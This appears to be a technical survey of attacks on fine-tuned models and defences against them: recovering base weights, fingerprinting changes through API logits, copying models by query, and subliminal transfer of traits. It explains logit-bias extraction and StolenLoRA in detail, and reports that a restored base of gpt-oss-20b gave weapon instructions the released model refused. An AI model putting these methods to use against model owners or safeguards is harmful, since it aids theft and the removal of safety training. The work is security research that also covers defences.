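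Averaging many fine-tuned versions would recover the base model if their changes pointed in unrelated directions and cancelled out. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports measurements that make this unlikely. One fine-tuned version of a multilingual model lay 6.34 from the released weights, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. If another version had moved equally far in an unrelated direction, the two would be about 9.0 apart. The ten versions in the study were only 6.5 to 7.8 apart, so their changes probably had a lot in common. Assuming that three of the closest versions had each moved by 6.34, their average would be about 5 from the base. Adding more versions would reduce the unrelated parts of the changes but not the shared part.

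After fine-tuning, 81% of the weights in that model's embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, were identical to the released ones in half precision. An attacker could recover many of these by looking for values that agree across fine-tuned versions. But in the inner layers sampled, only 6% or 7% of the weights were unchanged.

Rounding causes a milder form of the same problem for LoRA versions. If the developer merges each adapter and then stores the result in 16 bits, every version gets its own rounding errors, which have no low-rank structure. These errors limit how precisely the attacker can recover the base, even when the adapters meet every condition.

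### Defences

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024, and they pointed out that a developer can't retract weights that people have already downloaded. They suggested changing the training so that an attacker would need an impractical number of versions. A developer who hasn't released anything yet can do this with little extra work by fully fine-tuning the base once and making all the LoRA versions from the result, because an attacker can't distinguish changes shared by every version from the base itself.

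*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for models that run on users' devices. The method removes the strongest pieces of each protected base matrix, four by default, and adds them to each adapter. It then splits off the strongest pieces of the enlarged adapter and stores them in secure hardware as a key. An authorised device combines the remaining weights with the key to get the normal fine-tuned model, with less than 1% overhead. Without the key, the protected Stable Diffusion model produces meaningless images.

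When the researchers ran Spectral DeTuning on the protected files, the recovered weights stayed far from the original. This result was almost guaranteed, because every protected version is missing nearly the same strong pieces. The method can at best recover the damaged base, which the attacker already has.

Retraining was a harder test. The original model scored 0.267 on how well images match their captions, and the protected one scored 0.118. Fine-tuning on 100,000 images raised the protected model's score to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Ahn and colleagues consider this far below the original, but it is a substantial recovery. Removing 64 pieces instead of four limited the recovered score to 0.187. Ahn and colleagues claim practical resistance rather than cryptographic security, and they don't cover leaked keys. Someone with the keys to several adapters could reconstruct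 the ordinary merged models and run Spectral DeTuning on them.

Another option is to multiply each version's weights by a different secret matrix P, with compensating changes elsewhere in the model. The differences between versions then no longer have low rank. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) shows how to undo this scrambling when the base is public. If W is the base weights and ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, the scrambled weights are WP + ΔW·P, and the second term is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the first. The attacker can therefore search for a matrix that brings the scrambled weights close to W, and applying it largely restores the fine-tuned weights. This doesn't work directly when the base is secret. An attacker could presumably try to align the versions with one another instead, but any misalignment would add full-rank errors.

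### Restoring base-like behaviour

An attacker who only wants a model that behaves like the base may not need several fine-tuned versions. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, without its base. Within two weeks Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, published *gpt-oss-20b-base*, a version that continues text instead of answering questions. When it was given "What is the capital of France?", it continued with more quiz questions.

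Morris reasoned that most of what the model had learned before post-training was still in its weights, so a small change might restore the old behaviour. He trained a rank-16 adapter on the feedforward parts of just three layers, about 60 million parameters or 0.3% of the model's total. He used 1,500 training steps, each with 16 samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the training took four days on eight Nvidia H200 processors, and that the resulting model would give instructions that OpenAI's version refused to, such as how to build a weapon.

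Morris told VentureBeat that he had recovered the base model's "distribution", meaning its probabilities for the next token, "with some error". He didn't claim to have recovered its weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error without the original model. His training also pulled the model towards FineWeb, which may differ from the text OpenAI used. Some of the post-training clearly survived, because the model still sometimes acted as a chatbot when a prompt looked like a conversation, and it could work through reasoning problems in OpenAI's chat format.

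Recovering the exact base weights from this release would be much harder. There is no set of LoRA versions to compare, and OpenAI stores the expert layers, which contain over 90% of the parameters, at 4.25 bits per weight. Subtracting the exact base weights from gpt-oss-20b would give the real ΔW, which is what OpenAI's post-training changed. Subtracting Morris's model instead gives only his adapter with the sign reversed, apart from rounding.

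## What do a model's outputs reveal about the form of its modification?

An observer without the modified weights can still query the model and study its outputs. Before trying to copy the model, they may want to know whether it changed at all, which training method the developer used, which layers the training affected and at what rank, and whether two services run the same version. They can learn some of this from the outputs, but mostly when the service returns numerical scores as well as text.

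### Has the model changed at all?

Companies usually serve models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send queries. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single token of output can reveal very small changes to a model. The method sends the letter "x" ten times, records the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and repeats this later. The log-probabilities fluctuate, partly because the service processes each request alongside other users' requests, so one query isn't enough.

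The test averages each token's log-probability over each set of ten answers, then averages the absolute differences between the two sets across tokens. If one token's average moves from −0.10 to −0.16 and another's from −2.50 to −2.30, the result is (0.06 + 0.20)/2 = 0.13. To see whether this exceeds ordinary fluctuation, the researchers repeatedly shuffle all twenty answers into two random groups and count how often the groups differ at least as much.

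In a trial on 290 altered versions of five open models, the single-token test gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. A test based on 100 algebra questions did so 87.8% of the time, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Running the algebra test every hour would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $0.14 for the single-token test. The single-token test was also better at detecting small changes, including a single step of full fine-tuning.

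Every detection method had trouble with LoRA updates. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's low rank, but rank alone probably can't explain such a large gap, since cutting an update to rank 32 in Amazon's Nova models still left more than half its length. A likelier cause is that LoRA starts with one of its two factors at zero, and the researchers used the same very low learning rate (the size of each training step) for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Developers usually train LoRA adapters at higher rates, so their LoRA updates may be easier to detect.

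The researchers also monitored 189 live services for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed the details. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a new tokenizer rather than new weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other possible causes, including quantisation and a new system prompt (the hidden instructions a provider adds to each query). An alarm therefore shows only that something affecting the outputs has changed.

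### Why logits expose the last weight matrix

An observer can learn more by examining the last weight matrix, W. It multiplies an activation that has far fewer entries (h) than the vocabulary has tokens, so the logits can't vary freely. In a toy model with three tokens and h = 1, let W be the column (1, 2, −3). Every possible logit vector is then a multiple of that column. For example, an activation of 2 gives (2, 4, −6). In a real model, every logit vector is a linear combination of the h columns of W, and the set of all such combinations is W's column space.

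An observer can therefore find h, the model's width, by collecting logit vectors until new ones stop adding independent directions. Rounding makes this point hard to detect, so Carlini and colleagues computed the singular values of the collected vectors and looked for a sharp drop. They found a width of 2,047 for the public model Pythia-1.4B, whose true width is 2,048. The same calculation gives W up to an unknown h × h matrix, which is enough to identify W's column space.

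Observers could work out the hidden logits on commercial services by adding biases to chosen tokens. Suppose a bias of 20 brings the token "cat" into the visible top five with a log-probability of −0.1, while the normally most likely token falls to −12.1. The difference is 12, so without the bias the logit of "cat" would be 12 − 20 = −8 relative to that of the normally most likely token. With five visible tokens, each query can measure four new ones against this reference token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries per prompt.

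With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five models that were available in January 2024:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding W, up to the unknown matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

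OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the matrices only for ada and babbage. After they aligned each matrix with the real weights, its typical error was below 0.001, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix. These prices predate the restrictions that OpenAI and Google added to their APIs.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. For a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, the singular values of the outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only increase the measured width.

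### Telling one kind of update from another

Finlayson and colleagues proposed comparing the column space before and after an update, which could narrow down what the developer did:

| Logits | Column space | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | A new hidden prompt, or training that left W alone |
| Changed | Changed in a few directions | A LoRA update |
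| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

However, the test can recognise LoRA only if the adapter changes W. Developers often apply LoRA to attention matrices alone, as Hu and colleagues did with GPT-3, which leaves the column space unchanged. The observer would then see the same result as for a new hidden prompt.

Even when an adapter does change W, the LoRA test is only a proposal, and Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient algorithm for it to future work. In principle, the observer could pool outputs from before and after the update and count their independent directions. A rank-r change to W adds at most r directions, so a rank-16 adapter on a model of width 4,096 would give at most 4,112. But if Finlayson and colleagues guessed correctly about gpt-3.5-turbo, faulty outputs had added about 500 spurious directions to their data, which would easily hide the adapter's 16.

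The column space is more useful for identifying a particular version of a model. The researchers took an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model and checked whether it fitted the column spaces of several models. It fitted only the column space of its own checkpoint, not those of the checkpoints immediately before and after.

The same check can confirm a suspected base model if fine-tuning did not change W. An auditor can compute W's column space from the public weights and test whether a full logit vector from the service lies in it. A match is strong evidence that the service uses that base model, but a mismatch doesn't rule it out, because even light fine-tuning of W would break the match. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) uses the tighter constraint that a model's outputs lie on the surface of a high-dimensional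 ellipse.

### Comparing a private model with its public base

An observer who knows the base model can run it locally and send every query to both models. In *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this reveals about the training method. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods train only a small number of weights. Besides LoRA, they include inserting small new layers, training only the biases, and learning vectors that precede the input.

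The residual is the private model's output minus the base model's output on the same query. If the base model gives three labels the logits (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) and the private model gives (2.4, 0.1, −0.3), the residual is (1.4, −0.4, −0.5). For each query, the researchers recorded measures such as the residual's size, the change in the model's certainty and whether both models chose the same label. They summarised these measures over batches of 100 queries and also included the singular values of the matrix of residuals. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on models whose training method they knew, and used it to estimate the training method and rank of other models. They built all the test models themselves and didn't query any commercial service.

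The classifier can't determine an adapter's rank directly from the residuals. One of the tasks, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another and has three possible labels, so the residual matrix has rank at most three, whether the adapter's rank is 8 or 256. The classifier has to rely instead on how adapters of different ranks shift the answers, and these differences may depend on the task and the training settings.

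The researchers used full logits to get the results below for three older language models on MNLI and AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic. The rank test only distinguished between low (up to 16), medium (17 to 128) and high LoRA adapter ranks.

| Model and task | Method correct | Score from always guessing LoRA | Rank range correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
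| RoBERTa, MNLI | 21 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 7 of 12 |
| DeBERTa, MNLI | 12 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 4 of 9 |
| DeBERTa, AG News | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 8 of 9 |

Yao and colleagues compare the method scores with a chance level of one in four. All four scores are significantly higher, but this baseline is too low. The "always guessing LoRA" column assumes that the rank tests and method tests used the same LoRA runs, which seems likely given their numbers. If so, a classifier that always answered "LoRA" would have beaten the real one on BERT. The RoBERTa result and the DeBERTa result on AG News are still convincing, but the DeBERTa result on MNLI is much weaker.

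For rank, chance is one in three. Both scores of 8 out of 9 are significantly higher than chance, but the other two scores aren't. All these samples are small, and several results came from the same trained model with a different set of queries, so they aren't independent.

The study also aimed to find which layers the developer had changed, but it reports no separate score for this. Outputs may contain that information, but these experiments don't show how well anyone can extract it.

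### Unfamiliar methods and the wrong base

A classifier trained on a fixed list of methods will choose one of them even when the developer used something else. Yao and colleagues therefore added a test for unfamiliar adapters. They calibrated it on BERT models with LoRA ranks 8, 64 and 256, then tried it on others:

| Adapter | Flagged as unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| IA³, which rescales activations | 15 of 15 |
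| LoRA with a different rank in each layer | 13 of 15 |
| LoRA with a new rank | 42 of 60 |
| LoRA on different matrices | 8 of 15 |
| DoRA, which trains the size and direction of weights separately | 0 of 15 |
| LoRA plus a retrained final layer | 0 of 15 |

The test also wrongly flagged 6 of 45 familiar adapters. It missed every DoRA adapter, and for 93% of them the classifier gave a wrong answer a probability of at least 80%. The classifier's high confidence is therefore poor evidence that its answer is right unless the observer already knows which methods the developer might have used.

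The observer also needs the right base model. To test small mismatches, the researchers changed only their local copy of it, for example by rounding its weights or training it for up to 100 more steps. The classifier chose the right rank range in 63% to 82% of cases, compared with 71% for the exact base, so these mismatches did little harm. But their test for detecting a mismatch did no better than chance, so an observer who guessed wrong about the base would probably get no warning.

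### Recognising the same adapter

The same residuals can also link two services that use the same private adapter. Yao and colleagues trained several rank-64 LoRA adapters for the same task, on the same matrices of the same base model, so that only the training run differed. A second classifier then judged whether two sets of residuals came from the same adapter.

The researchers tested it on five adapters held out from training. Matching pairs scored higher than non-matching pairs 94% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 89% to 100%. At a threshold set to catch 95% of matches, 10% of non-matching pairs also passed. An auditor who compared a stolen adapter with 100 unrelated services could therefore expect about ten false matches. The scores are accurate enough to choose which services to investigate, but not to justify accusing anyone.

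The experiment doesn't show whether one version descends from another. Its matching pairs used exactly the same adapter, and its non-matching pairs used adapters from separate training runs. Testing descent would have required pairs in which one adapter was trained further to make the other.

### What is lost when a service returns less?

In another set of runs, Yao and colleagues limited the outputs that the classifier could use:

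| Output | Method correct (chance: 25%) | Rank range correct (chance: 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | 42% | 78% |
| Logits rounded to two decimals | 42% | 78% |
| Top logits only | 50% | 67% |
| Coarsely rounded top scores | 25% | 44% |
| Label only | 25% | 33% |

In Yao and colleagues' tests, hiding all but the top logits barely helped. The higher method score for top logits is probably noise, since anyone with the full logits can work out the top ones. Both scores fell to chance only when the model returned just the label. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also found that the top 20 logits leak a good deal of information, though about a model's input rather than its training. They were enough to predict many attributes that the query hadn't asked about with better than chance accuracy.

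Access to log-probabilities is also less common than it was in early 2024. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Their single-token test doesn't work on the rest.

Hiding the log-probabilities doesn't fully protect the last matrix if users can still add biases to tokens. An observer can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, and the bias required shows how far its logit was below the top token's. Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 queries per logit with their best version of this method, compared with 0.25 when they could see log-probabilities. Removing the bias option would have stopped both attacks, and in 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without biases. But customers use biases for legitimate purposes, such as blocking unwanted words.

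Long answers also make the modification harder to identify, even for an observer who can see every logit. Once the private model and its base have written different words, their next logits are responses to different texts, so the residual no longer isolates the effect of the fine-tuning. When Yao and colleagues let Llama models write freely, their classifier got the method right 50% of the time and the rank range 33% of the time. When they required one-token answers from Llama 3.1, both models responded to exactly the same text, and the classifier was right in all 36 method tests and all 27 rank tests, but few chatbots give only one-token answers.

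Text alone can still reveal something about a modification if the observer has many similar models to compare. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) trained 100 LoRA adapters for a small Qwen model on questions and answers from Yahoo. Only half of the adapters were trained on material about politics and government. They turned each model's answers into vectors, measured how far apart the models were, and trained a classifier on models whose group they knew.

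Questions about politics separated the groups best. Questions on topics that none of the adapters had seen worked much less well, though still better than chance, and a mixture of the two performed in between. The researchers' theory explains why more queries help. If the groups differ in one respect and 70% of the available queries reveal nothing about it, the probability that m random queries all miss it is 0.7ᵐ, or about 17% for five queries and 3% for ten.

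This approach reveals a topic in the training data, not the fine-tuning method or rank, and it requires comparable models whose training is known. More queries can't always make up for having too few of these models. In one simulation by Helm and colleagues, the groups differed in a combination of ten respects. With 100 labelled models, the classifier did no better than chance in about half the runs, however many queries they used.

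## Can the modified model be copied by querying it?

Someone who wants a working copy of a private model can send it many queries, record the answers and train another model to reproduce them, without knowing how the developer trained the original. A copier who knows the base model only has to learn the changes made by fine-tuning.

The copier loads the public weights W, attaches a new LoRA adapter BA and adjusts B and A to make the average of

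D( f(x; W + ΔW), f(x; W + BA) )

as small as possible over the queries x. D measures how far apart two answers are. The first answer comes from the service, and the copier computes the second locally. Nothing in this procedure forces BA to equal ΔW, because it only has to produce similar answers to the same queries.

### The advantage of a pretrained start

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, showed how well copying by query works when the original and the copy both start from BERT, a public language model. They had none of the original's training data. Their queries were either random strings of words or passages from Wikipedia, with questions made by shuffling words from the passage. In all but the last row of the table, each copy used as many queries as the original had training examples.

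| Task | Original's accuracy | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia | Agreement with original, Wikipedia | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2) | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 94.9 | $62 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 82.2 | $388 |
| Finding answers in a text (SQuAD) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 | $115 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 76.1 | Failed | 66.8 | 72.5 | $5 |
| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 76.1 | – | 72.7 | 84.7 | $516 |

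The SQuAD scores measure word overlap between two answers. On BoolQ, always giving the more common answer would score 62.1, so the cheap copy had learned very little.

To see how much pretraining helped the copy, the researchers also trained QANet, a small network with no pretraining apart from standard word vectors. When it learned from BERT's answers to real SQuAD questions, it scored 79.5, so it was large enough to do the task reasonably well. With the Wikipedia queries it scored only 58.9, while the BERT copy trained on the same kind of queries scored only 4.5 points below the original. Because a pretrained model already handles ordinary language, the copier can teach it the task with examples that make little sense.

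These copies were useful, but they did not reproduce the original's answers very faithfully. Krishna and colleagues trained five BERT models on the real SQuAD data, changing only the random seed, and these had an agreement score of 90.4 with one another on ordinary test questions. The Wikipedia copy scored only 86.6 against its original. A separately trained model would therefore have matched the original more closely than the copy did, without seeing any of its answers.

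### Copying an adapted image classifier

In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers made by adding a rank-4 LoRA adapter to a public vision transformer. The attacker knows the names of the classes, such as the bird species the service can recognise, but has none of the training photographs. A language model turns each name into descriptions that vary the subject, background, pose, lighting and style, and an image generator makes one picture from each description.

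In the simpler version of the attack, the copier sends 10,000 of these pictures to the service and trains an adapter on the answers. The second version tries to spend the queries where they help most:

1. Generate ten pictures per class and train a first adapter on them, using the class names as labels. This takes no queries.
2. Generate a new batch, half as large again as the number of queries planned for the round.
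3. If the copy agrees with a picture's intended label and is at least 95% confident, keep that label without asking the service.
4. From the remaining pictures, send the service those on which the copy is least confident.
5. Train on both groups, then repeat until the query budget runs out.

During training, the labels also shift gradually towards the copy's predictions, which reduces the effect of pictures that don't match their descriptions.

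The researchers tested both versions with the correct base and with a wrong base, a vision transformer of the same size but with different pretraining. All scores are accuracies on real test images.

| Dataset | Original | Same base, simple | Same base, selected | Wrong base, simple | Wrong base, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUBS200) | 88.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Objects (Caltech256) | 94.5 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 51.8 | 65.0 |
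| Indoor scenes (Indoor67) | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 59.2 | 65.1 |
| Food (Food101) | 91.1 | 79.0 | 80.6 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| Flowers (Flowers102) | 98.7 | 93.7 | 87.5 | 59.3 | 61.2 |

Selecting queries helped on every dataset when the base was wrong. With the right base, the gains were small, and selection did worse than sending everything on birds and flowers. KnockoffNets, an older attack that queries the service with real photographs from the web, scored 82.5 on food, beating both versions, but only 6.8 on birds with the wrong base.

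The paper's abstract reports a success rate of up to 96.60%, "even in cross-backbone scenarios", meaning with the wrong base. That figure comes from indoor scenes with the right base, and the best result with the wrong one is 76.09%. "Success" is the copy's accuracy divided by the original's, which is a weak measure of how closely the copy matches the original. A copy with 82.6% accuracy and an original with 85.5% could agree on anywhere from 68% to 97% of the images, depending on how much their errors overlap.

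Some of the copy's accuracy may not come from the original. Someone with an image generator and a list of bird species can train a bird classifier without copying another model, and the selected version of the attack partly does this. The final scores don't show how much the copy learned from the service and how much from the generated pictures. Wang and colleagues suspected that LoRA's small size makes adapted models easier to copy, but all their originals used LoRA, so the experiments can't confirm this.

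One defence is to train two adapters to be accurate on the task while making their output probabilities as different as possible. The service then picks one at random for each query. On birds, with the right base model, this cut KnockoffNets from 70.9 to 20.8 and the simple StolenLoRA attack by 23 points, but the selected version of StolenLoRA lost only about 10 points. This is probably because two accurate adapters have to agree on most pictures of birds but can differ widely on the unrelated photographs that KnockoffNets sends. A copier could also submit each picture several times and average the answers, which would remove much of the randomness.

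In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) propose that services generating text or images reuse the same random seeds across accounts for similar queries. A copier with hundreds of accounts would then collect many near-duplicates, while individual users would notice no difference.

### Copying an adapter during private training

A company may want to train its adapter on another organisation's data when neither side trusts the other. Several protocols let it do this without seeing the data. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that three of these protocols let the data owner copy the adapter without seeing it directly, by using its own examples as queries. In SAP, the data owner sees the activations that its examples produce after the adapted layers, and in PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning it sees the logits.

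The data owner knows the base model and the adapter's rank and position. It attaches a blank adapter of the same shape and trains that adapter to reproduce the values the owner saw. A passive attacker uses only the training examples. An active attacker also adds 512 public sentences to each batch to get more answers, and the protocols allow this.

The researchers used RoBERTa-large with a rank-4 adapter in its last eight layers. The company first trained the adapter on its own data, usually 4,000 examples, and then continued with 16 examples per class from the data owner. For comparison, they trained a local model on the data owner's examples alone. The table shows how often each copy gave the same label as the finished adapter, using values from only the last training step.

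| Task | Local model | SAP, activations | PrivTuner, logits | PrivTuner, extra sentences | SecP-Tuning, extra sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 90.6 | 99.2 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 94.3 |
| Reviews (Yelp) | 92.2 | 99.5 | 93.8 | 98.3 | 94.7 |
| News topics (AG News) | 89.8 | 98.6 | 90.0 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| Inference (RTE) | 72.4 | 93.0 | 66.7 | 87.8 | 82.9 |

The local scores are for SAP and PrivTuner. For SecP-Tuning they are up to 2.5 points lower.

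StolenLoRA reports accuracy ratios without comparing them to those of a locally trained model. On sentiment, the local model disagreed with the company's adapter only 9.4% of the time, because both had learned the same easy task. Using the activations cut that disagreement to 0.8%. Logits from the training examples alone helped much less, and on RTE they gave a worse copy than training locally without the protocol.

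A rough count explains the difference. The adapter has about 131,000 weights. A batch of 32 sentences with 17 tokens each, the average for SST-2, has about 557,000 activation values if the data owner sees every token. The same batch has only 64 logits, two per sentence. Adding 512 sentences raises this to 1,088 logits, still far fewer than the weights. Even so, the resulting copy agreed with the adapter on 97.8% of test sentences. So few numbers can't determine ΔW, but the copy can still agree because many different adapters give nearly the same labels on a task with two possible answers.

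### Training without revealing any answers

VeilTune, the protocol that Xie and colleagues designed in response, hides every value that depends on the adapter until training ends. It uses secret sharing, which splits each number into two random-looking parts that add up to it and gives one part to each party. For the number 7, one party might hold 5,312 and the other −5,305. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but to multiply two of them they must exchange messages and use random numbers that a third party prepared in advance.

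The data owner runs the layers below the adapter on its own computer and shares the results in this form. The two sides then do all the remaining steps on shares, including calculating gradients and updating the adapter. Only the company sees the finished adapter. The researchers proved that the data owner learns nothing about the adapter during training, provided that both sides follow the protocol and the third party doesn't collude with either.

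Much of VeilTune's design is meant to reduce overhead. It leaves out the padding that normally makes all the sentences in a batch equally long, which nearly halves the communication. It also uses a low-overhead rounding method that occasionally fails and shifts a value by about four billion. Such a failure produces gradients in the millions, while normal ones are around one or smaller, so the protocol cancels any step with a gradient above 10. It multiplies each update by a secret number, 0 to cancel it or 1 to keep it, and neither side finds out which steps were cancelled.

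| Task | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, VeilTune | Steps cancelled | Time, fast local network | Time, slower wide-area network | Data exchanged per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 10% | 2.5 hours | 27.7 hours | 3.9 TB |
| AG News | 87.6 | 87.0 | 40% | 6.1 hours | 68.1 hours | 10.7 TB |
| RTE | 66.5 | 65.0 | 40% | 6.5 hours | 68.4 hours | 11.4 TB |
| Yelp | 92.0 | 90.3 | 50% | 11.8 hours | 126.2 hours | 20.5 TB |

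VeilTune loses little accuracy, but training on only 32 labelled sentences takes 3.9 terabytes of traffic, which is a lot. It is still an improvement on SecP-Tuning, which reported 14.2 terabytes and 8.8 hours for the same task on its developers' own hardware. The proof covers only the training. If the company later sells access to the finished adapter, its customers, including the data owner, can collect answers and fit a copy to them in the usual way.

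### Why queries about one thing can teach another

Copying can also transfer behaviour unrelated to the queries. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model to prefer owls and had it write strings of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and proved a theorem that partly explains it. According to Kitkana and Arora's summary in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a copy picks up the original's trait if its starting weights are close enough to those the original started from, because the training step that imitates the answers is aligned with the step that would teach the trait.

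The argument is short in a simplified form. Suppose fine-tuning moved the base weights by a small ΔW. On a given query, the original's answer then differs from the base's by about JΔW, where J lists how strongly each weight affects the answer. A copier starts from the same base and takes one training step to reduce half the squared difference. With learning rate η, this moves the copy's weights by ηJᵀJΔW. The overlap between this movement and the real change is

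ΔW · ηJᵀJΔW = η‖JΔW‖².

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from ΔW, whatever the query was about.

A copy trained on the fine-tuned model's outputs can still miss most of ΔW. Take a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with base weights (0, 0) and fine-tuned weights (2, 1). For the query (1, 0), the fine-tuned model outputs 2 and the base outputs 0, so training a copy of the base on this query raises w₁. With enough repetitions, the copy's weights reach (2, 0) and it matches the fine-tuned model on this query. But w₂ is still 0, so for the input (0, 1) the copy outputs 0 instead of 1. Training the base on the query (1, −2) would not change its weights at all, because both models output 0.

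The theorem therefore holds only if the two models start from the same weights, the step is small, and the answers show some trace of the change. It guarantees only the direction of the first step, not how far the copy will get. That step changes the copy's weights and J, so the alignment could disappear afterward.

Kitkana and Arora trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They then trained a copy with the same starting weights to match just those three outputs, using only images of random noise. The copy still recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. The gradient for matching the extra outputs and the gradient for recognising digits were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of the steps.

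When the researchers removed the shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the copy matched the three outputs just as well as before. Two copies can therefore fit the observed answers equally well when only one has acquired the hidden skill, and someone who checks only the fit can't tell which one they have.

Ordinary queries may transfer less of the hidden change than these extra outputs do. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks on digits and pictures of clothing, then retrained them to confuse trousers with sandals. A copy that started from the unmodified network learned only from the retrained network's answers about digits. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, almost none of the confusion carried over. In an ordinary network with four hidden neurons, the copy's rate of confusion was 41% of the retrained network's, and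 wider networks transmitted less. Zhang and Chen also found that copying through extra outputs got worse once the retrained network had moved far from the base, where the approximation behind the theorem breaks down.

A language model can sometimes pick up another model's preference from its outputs even when the two didn't start from the same weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small Pythia models (the students) on numbers written by models with a preference for some animal (the teachers). When teacher and student started from the same pretrained model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any of the control models, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When they differed in their initial weights and in the order of their pretraining data, 19% of the students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points,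 though the largest increase was 61.1 points.

Part of the explanation is that the numbers themselves carry some information. Tang and colleagues replaced them with random numbers that matched only their overall frequencies, and this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect between identical Pythia models.

A preference for an animal is also a very simple trait to copy. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes most of the transfer to a single vector that shifts the model's activations. More complex functions seem harder to transmit. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students learned from filtered outputs of teachers that had been trained to imitate small random networks. The student beat a simple linear fit on three of the four outputs for the most successfully copied of the three networks, but on only one output for another.

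### Borrowing the change without training

Someone who can see the logits of a fine-tuned model may be able to apply its change to another model without any training. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) describes how to do this with a small model that exists in both a tuned and an untuned version. For each token, the method computes

large base + (small tuned − small untuned).

Suppose the large base model gives "yes" a logit of 2 and "no" a logit of 1. The small untuned model gives both words a logit of 1, and the small tuned model gives them 1.5 and 3, so the differences are 0.5 and 2. Adding these to the large model's logits gives 2.5 and 3, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". In the original experiments, the small pair was Llama 2-7B and its chat version, and the large base was a bigger Llama 2 model.

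The models have to share a vocabulary so that their logits correspond to the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this requirement by working with bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. With a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, the method improved Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination also outperformed the small tuned model alone.

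The result is exact only if the "large" base is the small untuned model itself, because the two then cancel and leave the tuned model. Otherwise, the method assumes that fine-tuning would have changed both bases' logits by the same amount, and this assumption can fail badly. Suppose the small untuned model gives "yes" a logit of 5 and "no" a logit of 1, and tuning reduces its overconfidence by changing these to 2 and 1. The large base was never overconfident and gives 3 and 1. All three models choose "yes", but the combination chooses "no", because its logits are 3 + (2 − 5) = 0 for "yes" and 1 + (1 − 1) = 1 for "no".

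The method also can't supply knowledge that the small model failed to learn, such as facts it missed in its fine-tuning data. A copier needs the tuned model's logits at every token, so the method doesn't work through an API that doesn't return them. If the owner closes the account, the copier loses access to the change, whereas a copier who had trained an adapter would still have it.

### Where copies depart from the original

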